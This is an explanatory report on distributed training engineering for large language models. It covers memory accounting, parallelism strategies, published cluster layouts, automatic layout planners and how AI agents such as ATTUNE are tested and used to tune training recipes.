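# Distributed training engineering and failure diagnosis: what AI agents have and have not been tested on

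## What a large training run is and what its engineers do

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many processors at once. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on it because a single processor has too little memory and is too slow. The processors are usually GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many arithmetic operations in parallel. A large run uses thousands of GPUs for weeks. Engineers plan the run, start it, monitor it and repair it when something breaks.

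Whether AI systems could do this engineering matters for predictions about AI. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that many forecasts of explosive progress assume AI will soon carry out AI research. Large training runs are a costly part of that research.

### One training step

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with fixed rules for combining them. Text enters as tokens, pieces of about four characters each in English. At every position in a text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. One such adjustment is a training step, and it has four parts:

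1. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers of the model. The program then computes the loss, which is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token.
2. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss through the layers and computes the gradient: for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
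3. In the gradient exchange, GPUs that have processed different text combine their gradients, so that all of them hold the same one. A run on a single GPU skips this part.
4. In the update, an algorithm called the optimizer changes the weights. The simplest rule is w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which take up about twice as much memory as the weights.

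*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GPT-2, an early, small language model with roughly 128 million weights. The single GPU had room for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at once and processed about 105,000 tokens per second. A typical batch for this model is 524,288 tokens, so the GPU processes it in 16 portions, adds up their gradients and only then updates the weights. The whole cycle takes about five seconds.

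At that speed, three billion tokens take about eight hours. The same tutorial estimates that training a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens would take more than three years on one GPU, under the rough assumption that speed falls in proportion to size. Memory is an even tighter limit. Storing a model's 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes 200 GB, and training often needs four to ten times that much.

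### Thousands of GPUs in step

The simplest remedy is to give every GPU a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. With eight GPUs in the GPT-2 example, each processes two portions instead of sixteen. The GPUs then combine their gradients, a block of about 256 MB, and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers also split the model across GPUs, which then have to exchange more data within each step.

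Each GPU normally has its own process, and each process has a number, its rank. The processes combine their gradients with an all-reduce, which is one kind of collective, a communication step that every rank in a group must join in the same order. In one common version, p GPUs form a ring and cut the gradient into p chunks. Each GPU passes chunks to its neighbor, which adds its own values. After p − 1 rounds every GPU holds one finished chunk, and p − 1 more rounds pass the finished chunks to every GPU. Each GPU sends 2(p − 1)/p times the size of the gradient. For eight GPUs and a 256 MB gradient, that is 448 MB, against 1.8 GB if each sent its whole gradient to the seven others. If one GPU stops sending, none of the others can finish.

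Training of this kind is synchronous, meaning no rank starts the next step until all have finished the current one. If rank i needs time tᵢ for its share of the arithmetic, the step takes roughly max(t₁, …, t_N) plus any part of the exchange that does not overlap with computation. The average time hardly matters because every rank has to wait for the slowest. In a job with 10,000 GPUs, if one needs 1.2 seconds and the rest need 1.0, the other 9,999 are idle for 0.2 seconds in every step.

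Connections between GPUs also vary in speed. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs. Fast dedicated links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, connect the GPUs within a node. Traffic between nodes crosses the data-center network, which has less bandwidth and longer delays and is more prone to congestion. Some ways of splitting a model require GPUs to exchange data every millisecond or two, so engineers try to keep those exchanges within a node.

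The usual gauge of how well all this works is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations the model needs per token) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak operations per second of one GPU)

The values can look low to a newcomer. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports about 17 to 22% for a model with 20 billion weights and 9 to 12% for one with 2 billion. The runs were on Aurora, a machine with Intel GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory. Time spent waiting for memory, the network and slower ranks lowers the figure.

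### A run from start to finish

Foreman's lecture follows a family of runs called AuroraGPT, including some that failed. Well before the first training step, the team converts raw text to tokens, fixes the proportions of its sources, and records every software version and data file so that it can repeat a run exactly. It also chooses the run's full configuration, or recipe, which includes how to split the model, the batch size, the learning rate, and the memory and communication settings. These choices interact. Up to a certain batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps. Beyond that size, adding GPUs helps little and training becomes less stable.

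Engineers next run tests at growing scale. In one test that needs little compute, they raise the learning rate over a few hundred training steps, then pick a value just below the point where the loss explodes. But small tests can mislead. In Foreman's comparison on a 2-billion-weight model, a new optimizer called mano reached a lower loss than the standard AdamW at a batch of 48 sequences (3.63 against 3.80). At 384 sequences, AdamW had the lower loss (2.71 against 2.88) because the team had tuned mano's learning rate for the small batch. At 80 billion weights, three optimizers failed within 14 steps at learning rates chosen by the few-hundred-step test. Foreman estimates that one of these failures used about 6,100 node-hours.

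The training software also changes. Foreman's team merged 46 updates from the upstream project in seven weeks. After each one, the team ran 50 training steps and required the loss, gradient size and peak memory to match an earlier run bit for bit.

Even launching a run is an engineering problem, because loading PyTorch, the library most training code uses, means opening thousands of small files. When 50,000 ranks do that at once, they overload the shared file system. The Argonne team instead copies the software to a few nodes, which pass it on to others. This method reaches 4,096 nodes in 751 seconds.

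Once the job runs, engineers watch dashboards of loss, gradient size and throughput. The job also saves checkpoints, which contain the weights, the optimizer's memory, the position in the data and everything else needed to resume. For the 20-billion-weight model, a checkpoint is 232 GB, and a plain save stops training for about 24 seconds. The best interval between saves balances the time spent saving against the work lost to failures. Suppose a save takes C seconds, a failure comes every M seconds on average, and the team saves every T seconds. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. Each failure loses T/2 seconds of work on average, which is a share T/(2M) of the time. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, at T = √(2CM). With C = 24 seconds and a failure every three hours, T is 12 minutes. Foreman gives the same rule in words, but its interval is somewhat longer, at tens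 of minutes.

When a run fails, a person or a program has to respond. One Friday evening in May 2026, an AuroraGPT job logged step 37 and then stopped producing output, with no error message. A watchdog program stopped the job after 30 minutes. The recovery script had no error trace, so it guessed that the node hosting rank 0 was at fault, replaced it, and relaunched the job. The new attempt reached step 296 before its booked time ran out. The system had resumed training without an engineer's help, as intended, but it had not found the cause of the failure.

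A retry is often enough. Foreman divides faults into transient ones, which a retry fixes, and systemic ones, such as a corrupt data file or a configuration bug, which recur after a retry. Telling them apart takes judgment, and it is harder when the job keeps running and only the loss looks odd. The team can wait, or return to a checkpoint and change something, and either choice may waste days of computing. To interpret the loss, the team also has to know what changes were planned for the run. The longest AuroraGPT run took 154,391 steps over 7.77 trillion tokens. Its data mixture was changed twice, and the loss dropped visibly each time, as intended. The final loss was 2.03, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13% for the correct next token.

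### Three skills

This work draws on three distinct skills. The first is making a run fast, which engineers measure in tokens per second or MFU. The second is keeping it running, which means noticing that it has stopped or slowed, finding the faulty part, and restarting with little lost work. The third is keeping what the model learns correct, and no single metric is enough to check this. Foreman treats a falling loss as necessary but not sufficient, and relies on separate tests of the model's abilities to confirm that it is learning.

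A run can do well on one measure and badly on another. The job that hung in May had run at normal speed at step 37, and a job that reads a corrupt file can run for days at full speed. The skills also conflict with each other. Saving checkpoints in the background cut the stall for the 20-billion-weight model from 23.6 to 5.4 seconds. A first version would have passed a review that looked only at throughput, but on 512 nodes or more it competed with the collectives for the same network and crashed the job.

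### How AI agents are tested

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a shell, a code editor and a job launcher. It assesses the situation, issues a command, reads the result and continues. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop and passes the model's commands to the tools.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of the format used in most tests of agents on machine-learning work. Each agent gets an isolated folder with a dataset, a simple training script and a scoring script it may not change. The agent has one A100 GPU, no internet access and 40 to 120 minutes to produce a better model, which a program then scores. One of the seven tasks is to train a small language model on about a million characters of Shakespeare.

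Among other tests, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) allows up to 24 hours on one GPU. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and scores each result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. *InferenceBench* (2026), which is about running finished models, uses a single H100 for its main results and lists multi-GPU work as out of scope.

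*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), one of the better-known tests, gives an agent one H100, 10 hours and a small language model of 1.7 to 4 billion weights. The agent must improve the model's score on a chosen exam, such as one in mathematics or coding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the same hardware and time limit on its *PostTrainBench* page. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the model makers' own versions. Newer models have since appeared, so those scores are a poor guide to today's agents. The single-GPU limit still applies, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reflect distributed training. The limit also explains the format's appeal, because they estimate that one attempt costs only up to about $30 in GPU time.

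RE-Bench is a larger benchmark from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It compares agents with human experts on research engineering, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), and has seven automatically scored tasks. Kampa and colleagues list a limit of 8 hours, while Garikaparthi and colleagues list 8 to 32 hours and 640 GB of GPU memory. That much memory corresponds to eight H100s, or one full node, but the figure covers the whole benchmark, so individual tasks may use fewer GPUs. Based on these figures, RE-Bench can include work across several GPUs but not across nodes.

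A test can also involve several GPUs without testing distributed training. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gives agents four simulated H100s, or eight in one task, but each job uses only one, so no GPU ever waits for another in a collective. The paper does offer a useful finding about planning experiments. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimizers. It kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time but took 19.0 hours, where a careful schedule needed 4.0, because it finished dozens of runs that could no longer affect the answer.

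An agent with one GPU can still show some of the skills a training engineer needs, such as speeding up a kernel (a program that performs one operation on the GPU), finding a workable learning rate, or noticing that a loss is diverging. But it has no other ranks to wait for, and its hardware is unlikely to fail within a few hours. The 2026 benchmarks that span several machines mostly score speed.

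The automatic score is a separate limit, because someone has already decided what the agent should improve. Kirgis and colleagues note that such scores don't measure choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognizing that an approach has failed. When they gave agents six days on two open research questions, the agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both papers. Those were research projects rather than broken training runs, but an engineer whose log stops at step 37 also has to form hypotheses and decide how to test them. It is unclear how much of these three skills a test with one GPU or one node, a few hours and an automatic score can measure.

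## How a model is split across thousands of GPUs

Engineers planning how to split a model start with memory. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper whose methods are now common in training software, counts the memory needed for mixed-precision training with Adam, a standard optimizer. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit weights and gradients because GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers faster. The optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that rounding does not erase small updates. It also keeps two 32-bit running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses.

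Plain 32-bit training also takes 16 bytes per parameter, divided differently, so mixed precision saves no memory here. Newer recipes can take less. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from SK Telecom, describes 8-bit working weights and 16-bit running averages, which bring the total to about 13 bytes.

| Bytes per parameter | 32-bit | Mixed precision | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
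| Working weights | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradients | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Master copy of weights | none | 4 | 4 |
| Average gradient | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 13 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters needs 6.48 TB, which would fill 81 GPUs of 80 GB. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. Activations grow with the amount of text. In *ZeRO*'s example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs 24 GB for the items in the table and about 60 GB for the activations of 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens. Saving only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by 33%.

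### Sharding the copies

Giving every GPU a full copy of the model, which engineers call data parallelism, does nothing about this. A model with 7.5 billion parameters takes 120 GB on each GPU, however many there are. *ZeRO* keeps the division of the batch but shards what the copies have in common. With N GPUs, the memory per parameter falls in three stages:

- Stage 1 shards the optimizer state, meaning the master weights and both averages, and needs 4 + 12/N bytes.
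- Stage 2 also shards the gradients and needs 2 + 14/N bytes.
- Stage 3 also shards the working weights and needs 16/N bytes.

On 64 GPUs, the 120 GB becomes 31.4, 16.6 and 1.9 GB.

The first two stages add no traffic because a ring all-reduce already consists of two collectives, a reduce-scatter that adds up the chunks and an all-gather that passes the sums around. Under ZeRO, each GPU updates its own chunk of the weights between the two, so the all-gather distributes new weights instead of gradients. In stage 3, no GPU keeps all the weights, so the GPUs gather each layer just before using it, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. With the reduce-scatter for gradients, that makes three transfers instead of two, or 1.5 times the traffic. This approach is also called fully sharded data parallelism, or FSDP.

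Stage 3 would reduce the 405-billion-parameter model to 0.4 GB per GPU on 16,384 GPUs, but several GPUs would still have to share the work on each sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its model of that size on batches of 2,048 sequences, which is only one sequence for every eight of the 16,384 GPUs. A batch eight times larger would give each GPU its own sequence but could harm learning. Traffic is also a problem. The weights take up 810 GB at two bytes each, and every node would have to receive all of them twice per step and exchange gradients of at least the same size. Over eight 400-gigabit links, this would take about six seconds, which is about as long as the computation for the whole step at the speed Meta reports.

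### Splitting the work on a sequence

Tensor parallelism divides individual weight matrices. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies the result by a matrix B. One GPU can take half the columns of A and the matching rows of B, and another GPU the other halves. Each finishes both multiplications alone, but its result is only a partial sum, and the two GPUs must add their results before the next layer can start. By the formula that Avesani and colleagues give for activations, the block of data to add has this size:

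sequences × tokens per sequence × numbers per token × bytes per number

One sequence of 8,192 tokens, with 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, takes up 268 MB. Two parts of a layer need this addition: attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a run of consecutive layers called a stage. Activations cross between GPUs only at stage boundaries, in a message from one sender to one receiver. This creates much less traffic, but the GPUs are idle at the start and end of each step. To limit the idle time, engineers split the batch into m microbatches so that different stages can work on different microbatches at once.

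Suppose there are p stages, and each needs time t_f for the forward pass of one microbatch and t_b for the backward pass. The last stage cannot start until the first microbatch has passed through the other p − 1 stages, which takes (p − 1)t_f. After its final backward pass, it is idle for another (p − 1)t_b while the gradients travel back to the first stage. Its useful work takes m(t_f + t_b). The idle share of the step is therefore

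(p − 1)(t_f + t_b) ÷ [(m + p − 1)(t_f + t_b)] = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With 16 pipeline stages, the idle share of total time is 48% for 16 microbatches and about 10% for 128. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) instead divides idle time by useful time, which gives (p − 1)/m for p stages and m microbatches, or 94% and 12% in these cases. Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

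If every stage runs all its forward passes first, it has to store activations for all m microbatches. Alternating forward and backward passes limits this to about p microbatches. Engineers can also give each GPU V smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model, which divides the idle time by V but requires more messages. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim et al., 2026) describes newer schedules that split the backward pass in two. A stage first computes the gradients that the previous stage is waiting for, and can compute the gradients of its own weights later, when it would otherwise be idle.

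Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing whole experts on different GPUs. Experts are small feed-forward networks; a layer has many of them, and a router sends each token to only a few. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. All 685 billion still have to be in memory. Engineers keep each expert whole because tensor parallelism would cut its small matrices into even smaller pieces, which GPUs multiply inefficiently.

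Tokens then have to travel to their experts and back. Each trip is an all-to-all, a collective in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Per trip, a GPU sends about

T × K × h × (EP − 1)/EP

numbers, where T is its count of tokens, K the experts per token, h the numbers per token and EP the number of GPUs that share the experts. For 4,096 tokens, K = 8, h = 7,168 and EP = 8, that comes to 411 MB at two bytes per number. Raising EP further hardly changes the volume, but the group then extends over several nodes, where bandwidth is about ten times lower. NVIDIA's report puts the cost at up to 60% of training time for models like DeepSeek-V3 if nobody optimizes it. Routing is also uneven, so a GPU with popular experts can delay the others or run out of memory.

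Context parallelism splits the sequence across GPUs, which helps when one long document produces more activations than a GPU can hold. Attention complicates this because each position draws on all the earlier ones, including those on other GPUs. Llama 3's software therefore collects the necessary data (the keys and values) from all GPUs in the group with an all-gather. For long sequences, this takes little time compared with computing attention, because attention work grows with the square of the length and the data only in proportion to it. Later positions also require more work, so giving each GPU one consecutive piece of equal length would overload the last GPU. Meta's engineers cut the sequence into twice as many chunks as there are GPUs and give each GPU an early chunk and a late one. With two GPUs, one takes chunks 0 and 3 and the other takes 1 and 2.

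### Where each kind of traffic belongs

| Method | Communication | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, ZeRO stages 1–2 | reduce-scatter, all-gather | once per step | data-center network |
| Data, ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP | all-gather, reduce-scatter | every layer | data-center network |
| Tensor | all-reduce, or all-gather and reduce-scatter | twice per layer in each pass | within a node |
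| Expert | all-to-all | twice per expert layer in each pass | within a node if the group fits |
| Context | all-gather or ring exchange | every attention layer | within a node or between nearby nodes |
| Pipeline | single messages | every microbatch at every stage boundary | between nodes |

The effect of a slow link depends on how often GPUs communicate and whether they have other work to do while the data moves. With FSDP, a GPU can fetch the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer, so a slow link does little harm. In tensor parallelism, the next operation usually can't start until the data arrives. *WLB-LLM* (2025) cites the heavy traffic of tensor parallelism as the reason for keeping it within a node.

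### Two published layouts

Meta documented the layout of Llama 3 405B unusually well, though the model is now old. In the table, TP, CP, PP and DP are the degrees of tensor, context, pipeline and data parallelism, and their product is the number of GPUs.

| GPUs | TP | CP | PP | DP | Tokens per sequence | Sequences per replica | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 32 | 43% |
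| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 16 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 16 | 38% |

The tensor degree is 8 because a node has eight GPUs. Splitting the weights only eight ways would leave 101 GB on each 80 GB GPU. Sixteen pipeline stages reduce this to 6.3 GB, and the engineers could then train on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations. They used a memory estimator and a performance projection tool to choose among layouts. Each copy of the model, called a replica, spans 128 GPUs, so 16,384 GPUs hold 128 replicas.

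In this layout, each replica gets only 16 sequences per step, so m can be at most 16, and the simple formula gives an idle share of 48%. To reach 41% of peak overall, the GPUs would then have had to run at 79% while busy, which is implausible. But Meta gave each GPU several groups of layers, which must have removed much of the idle time. With four groups per GPU, for example, the idle share would be 19%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the drop from 43% to 41% to the smaller batch per replica. In the last phase, sequences were 16 times longer and the context degree rose to 16, so each GPU still handled 8,192 tokens per sequence.

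SK Telecom trained A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts model, for about 70 days on 512 B200 GPUs in 64 nodes. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes eight pipeline stages, an expert-parallel degree of 8 and no tensor parallelism. Each stage has 64 GPUs in eight groups of eight, and each group splits a layer's 256 experts evenly, with 32 on each GPU. The expert-parallel degree is 8 so that the all-to-all communication stays on the fast links within a node. This communication still occupies 24 to 32 of the processor blocks on every GPU, which would otherwise do the model's arithmetic.

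The previous model, A.X K1, used 16 stages on H200s, which have less memory. SK Telecom's engineers say that halving the number of stages lowered the idle time, but the effect should be small according to the formula, because a shorter pipeline also spreads the batch over more replicas, leaving each with fewer microbatches. With eight stages, there are 64 replicas, each with 256 of the batch's 16,384 sequences. In microbatches of four, m is 64 and the idle share is 9.9%. With 16 stages, there would be 32 replicas, m would be 128, and the idle share would be 10.5%. The engineers also gave each GPU two groups of layers, which helps more and brings the share with eight stages down to about 5%. Early in training, when the batch was only 2,048 sequences, this layout would have left the GPUs idle about 30% of the time.

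For longer sequences, the team used a context degree of 2 at 32,000 tokens and 8 at 128,000, and cut the microbatch from four sequences to one. Each GPU therefore worked on about 16,000 tokens at a time throughout the run.

Removing the pipeline eliminates its idle time, whereas shortening it may not save much. *LLM360 K2* (2025) trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 A100s with a tensor degree of 8, four pipeline stages and 15 replicas. *K2-V2* (2025) trained its successor without a pipeline on H200s with 141 GB of memory each, and recommends considering this when memory is sufficient and the batch is small. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a 375-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which it splits along only two axes.

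A poor choice of layout can greatly reduce training throughput. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), changing the layout to 16 pipeline stages and an expert-parallel degree of 8 raised throughput by 174%. The original layout was unusually slow because of constraints in the cluster's network, so other clusters might gain less.

### Communication at 100,000 GPUs

A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network and communication library that Meta built for Llama 4. Compared with messages within a rack, latency is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as high between zones, and 30 times as high between buildings.

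This latency slows ring algorithms the most because it recurs in every round, and an all-gather around a ring of 1,024 GPUs takes 1,023 rounds. Meta's engineers added algorithms such as recursive doubling, in which the data on each GPU doubles every round, so ten rounds are enough. They also had to rework the messages between pipeline stages. NVIDIA's standard library, NCCL, copies data through buffers in chunks of 128 to 512 KB, which are too small to keep a long link busy. Sending data directly from its original memory avoids the copies, but it put so much data on the network at once that performance was disappointing until the team capped the amount in transit. Meta's new library shortened training steps by up to 12% and, at 96,000 GPUs, made startup up to 11 times faster.

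### What disappears on one GPU

On a single GPU, every degree of parallelism is 1, so the idle share (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) is zero, no gradient leaves the GPU, and there is no placement to choose. A program whose ranks call collectives in different orders would hang on a cluster, but it runs normally on one GPU because a collective with one member finishes immediately.

An agent can still practice memory accounting, choosing a microbatch size and deciding which activations to recompute on one GPU. The best choices may differ on a cluster, though. For A.X K2, recomputing all activations was faster overall than recomputing only some, because it freed memory for larger microbatches. These spread the pipeline and kernel-launch overheads over more text, but only the kernel-launch overhead exists on one GPU. A node with eight GPUs is enough for real tensor and expert parallelism, but all its traffic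 stays on the fast links inside the node.

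## Choosing the split: automatic planners and language-model agents

Engineers can find a good parallelism layout by trial and error, but this often takes days of cluster time. Programs called planners instead estimate how fast each layout would run and search for the best one. More recently, companies such as Google and Amazon have used language-model agents to choose the layout, some of which launch and measure real training runs.

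### How a planner works

A planner takes a description of the model and the cluster and returns a layout, which specifies how to split each layer, where to cut the model into pipeline stages and which GPUs receive each part. The number of possible layouts is very large. *TANGRAM* (Tao, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are (L − 1 choose S − 1) ways to cut L layers into S stages. For 40 layers and eight stages, that is about 15 million, before the planner considers any other kind of parallelism.

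Nobody can run them all, so planners rely on a cost model, a set of formulas that predict the time and memory a layout needs. The planner times a few layers on real GPUs. For each transfer, it divides the volume of data, which formulas such as those of Amer and colleagues provide, by the bandwidth of the link. Together these give tᵢ, the time that pipeline stage i needs for the forward and backward pass of one microbatch. With p stages and m microbatches, a step takes about

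T = (t₁ + … + t_p) + (m − 1) × max(t₁, …, t_p)

The first term is the time one microbatch needs to pass through the whole pipeline. After that, the slowest stage limits how often another microbatch can finish. With four stages of 10 ms each and 16 microbatches, the step takes 190 ms. If one stage instead takes 12 ms and the others are slightly faster, so that the sum is still 40 ms, the step takes 220 ms. A planner therefore looks for stages that take nearly equal time and fit in memory.

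Alpa, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, searches on two levels. The inner search takes a possible stage and a group of GPUs, and decides how to split each operator, such as a matrix multiplication. Each way of splitting an operator has a cost c. If two neighboring operators need their data arranged differently, the GPUs must also exchange data, at a cost r. Alpa picks one option for each operator so as to minimize

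Σ c(option for u) + Σ r(option for u, option for v)

where the second sum covers every pair of operators u and v that pass data from one to the other. With variables that can only be 0 or 1, this becomes an integer linear program, a type of problem for which standard solvers exist.

The outer search chooses the cuts by dynamic programming. Suppose no stage may take longer than some limit t_max, and let F(k, d) be the smallest total time for layers k to L on d GPUs. In slightly simplified form,

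F(k, d) = min over j and g of [t(k…j, g) + F(j + 1, d − g)]

Here layers k to j form the next stage, g is the number of GPUs it gets, and t is the time the inner search found for it. The best arrangement of the last ten layers on 16 GPUs is the same whatever comes before them, so the planner computes it once and reuses it. The planner repeats the search for different values of t_max and keeps the plan with the smallest T.

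Tangram, a planner from Imperial College London, extends this approach to clusters that mix old and new GPUs. For a 40-layer model on 512 GPUs, Tao and colleagues estimate that a second GPU type multiplies the number of layouts by about 10¹³. Tangram avoids most of that search by grouping similar GPUs into "islands". It uses an existing planner, such as Alpa or the newer Aceso, to find the best way to run each slice of the model on each island, then joins the slices into a pipeline by dynamic programming. In one test, skipping duplicate and badly balanced slice-island pairs cut planning time from 5.1 hours to 12 minutes without changing the resulting plan.

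On 16 GPUs of two types, Tangram's plans were on average 1.4 times as fast as Aceso's and 2.1 times as fast as those of two planners designed for mixed clusters. In another test, Tangram halved the step time by leaving the slower half of the GPUs unused. When all GPUs are the same, Tangram only matches the planner it calls. Tao and colleagues trained on at most 16 GPUs, so they have not shown that the plans work well on thousands.

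Other planners replace the search algorithm with one that learns. In *Learning to Shard*, Yin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to propose layouts for running finished models rather than training them. The network received its three best proposals so far as input, and its reward depended on predicted speed, with a bonus for beating its previous best. After 4,000 attempts, its best layouts were up to 6% faster than the best found by an exhaustive search of standard ways to split each operator. The gain is small and was measured only in a simulator. The team had checked the simulator against standard layouts, but the winning layouts were unusual.

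### Where cost models fail

A planner can't choose an option that its cost model leaves out. On a mixed cluster, Metis was up to two times slower than Aceso, even though Metis is designed for mixed clusters and Aceso treats all GPUs as identical. Tao and colleagues explain that this is because Aceso can recompute activations to save memory and Metis cannot. None of the eleven planners in their survey considers both recomputation and expert parallelism, which many current mixture-of-experts models need.

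Planners can also misestimate memory use. If an estimate is too low, the run crashes, and if it is too high, the planner rejects layouts that would have worked. In Tangram's tests, Metis rejected some workable layouts because it overestimated their memory use. Tao and colleagues had to reduce overestimates in Alpa and another planner before they could compare the planners fairly.

Real software also has problems that no formula for arithmetic and bandwidth would predict, and engineers discover them by running the job. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ATTUNE* that on one model, a context-parallel degree above 4 made a single training step last about 1,800 seconds. On another, a degree of 8 combined with several groups of layers per GPU made the job hang at the first step.

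### An agent that runs experiments

Fan and colleagues built ATTUNE at Amazon to automate that kind of testing. It starts from a working recipe and tries to make it faster within the user's GPU-hour budget. ATTUNE gives a general coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in most of the tests) written search rules, helper scripts and a catalog of what each setting did in earlier projects.

Before each run, the agent writes down what it thinks limits the speed, which change should help, and by how much. It then changes one setting, or one set of interdependent parallelism degrees, so that it can attribute the result to that change. Before using a setting, it has to read the training framework's code for it, because some settings silently override others. A typical run lasts 14 training steps, of which the last ten count. The agent reads the log and, if the cause of the slowness is still unclear, records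 a detailed trace from one GPU in each pipeline stage.

Ordinary scripts outside the agent's control score the runs and count every one, including failures, against the budget. They block repeat runs of the same recipe and require a candidate to beat the current best by at least 3%. Throughput varies from run to run, so without that margin, the recipe with the highest measurement among 20 equally fast ones would look like an improvement.

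In one campaign on GLM-4.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters, the public recipe ran at 728 tokens per second per GPU on 128 B200s. It used a tensor-parallel degree of 2, eight pipeline stages and an expert-parallel degree of 16. The agent suspected that communication and the overhead of launching many small kernels were limiting throughput.

The agent first moved the expert traffic inside a node by using 16 pipeline stages and an expert-parallel degree of 8. The speed hardly changed, so the agent concluded that the placement of experts did not matter. It then dropped tensor parallelism, which should have removed a lot of communication. But the job ran out of memory with both 8 and 16 stages, because each GPU now had to store the activations of whole sequences.

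The agent then kept the 16 stages and turned on full recomputation of activations. It expected the extra arithmetic to slow training only slightly because the GPUs were often idle between kernels. Throughput rose 47%, to 1,073. The deeper pipeline also added little idle time because each replica had 256 microbatches. By the simple pipeline formula, going from 8 to 16 stages raises the idle share only from 2.7% to 5.5%.

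When the agent went back to 8 stages and spread the experts over several nodes again, the job ran about 38% slower. Its earlier conclusion about expert placement held only for the slow recipe, in which other delays hid the time taken by expert traffic. A cost model that estimates each delay separately can be wrong in the same way. The agent tried a few more changes and stopped after using a third of its budget. In a final measurement, its recipe was 55% faster than the public one.

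The other two campaigns on GLM-4.5 gained only 22% and 25%. The written rules required the agent to retry with full recomputation when a layout ran out of memory, but in those campaigns it did not do so for this layout. Fan and colleagues now want to enforce such rules in code.

### How much faster the recipes became

| Model | GPUs | MFU before | MFU after | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 H100 | 27.9% | 30.7% | 10% |
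| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 H100 | 30.1% | 35.3% | 17% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 8 H100 | 33.4% | 35.8% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 H100 | 36.4% | 46.0% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200 | 3.2% | 8.5% | 164% |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200 | 7.2% | 9.7% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 B200 | 22.2% | 23.7% | 7% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 H100 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0% |

The first four rows use NVIDIA's own benchmark recipes on NVIDIA's software, with one campaign each. For the other four models, Fan and colleagues moved public recipes to a different training framework and averaged three campaigns.

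The gain depends mostly on how well the starting recipe suited the cluster. The MiniMax-M2 recipe was written for reinforcement learning on twice as many GPUs, and it offloaded the optimizer state to CPU memory, which is slow to access. All three campaigns stopped offloading it. The recipes for Llama-3.1-405B and Mixtral-8x22B were vendor benchmarks for the same hardware, and the agent found little or no improvement on them.

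Even when changing the recipe would gain little, training may still have room to get faster. NVIDIA reports 661 tokens per second per GPU for Llama-3.1-405B in its own training software, 57% more than ATTUNE reached. Part of the difference comes from work that the framework ATTUNE tuned does between steps. ATTUNE changes settings but not framework code, which an engineer could rewrite.

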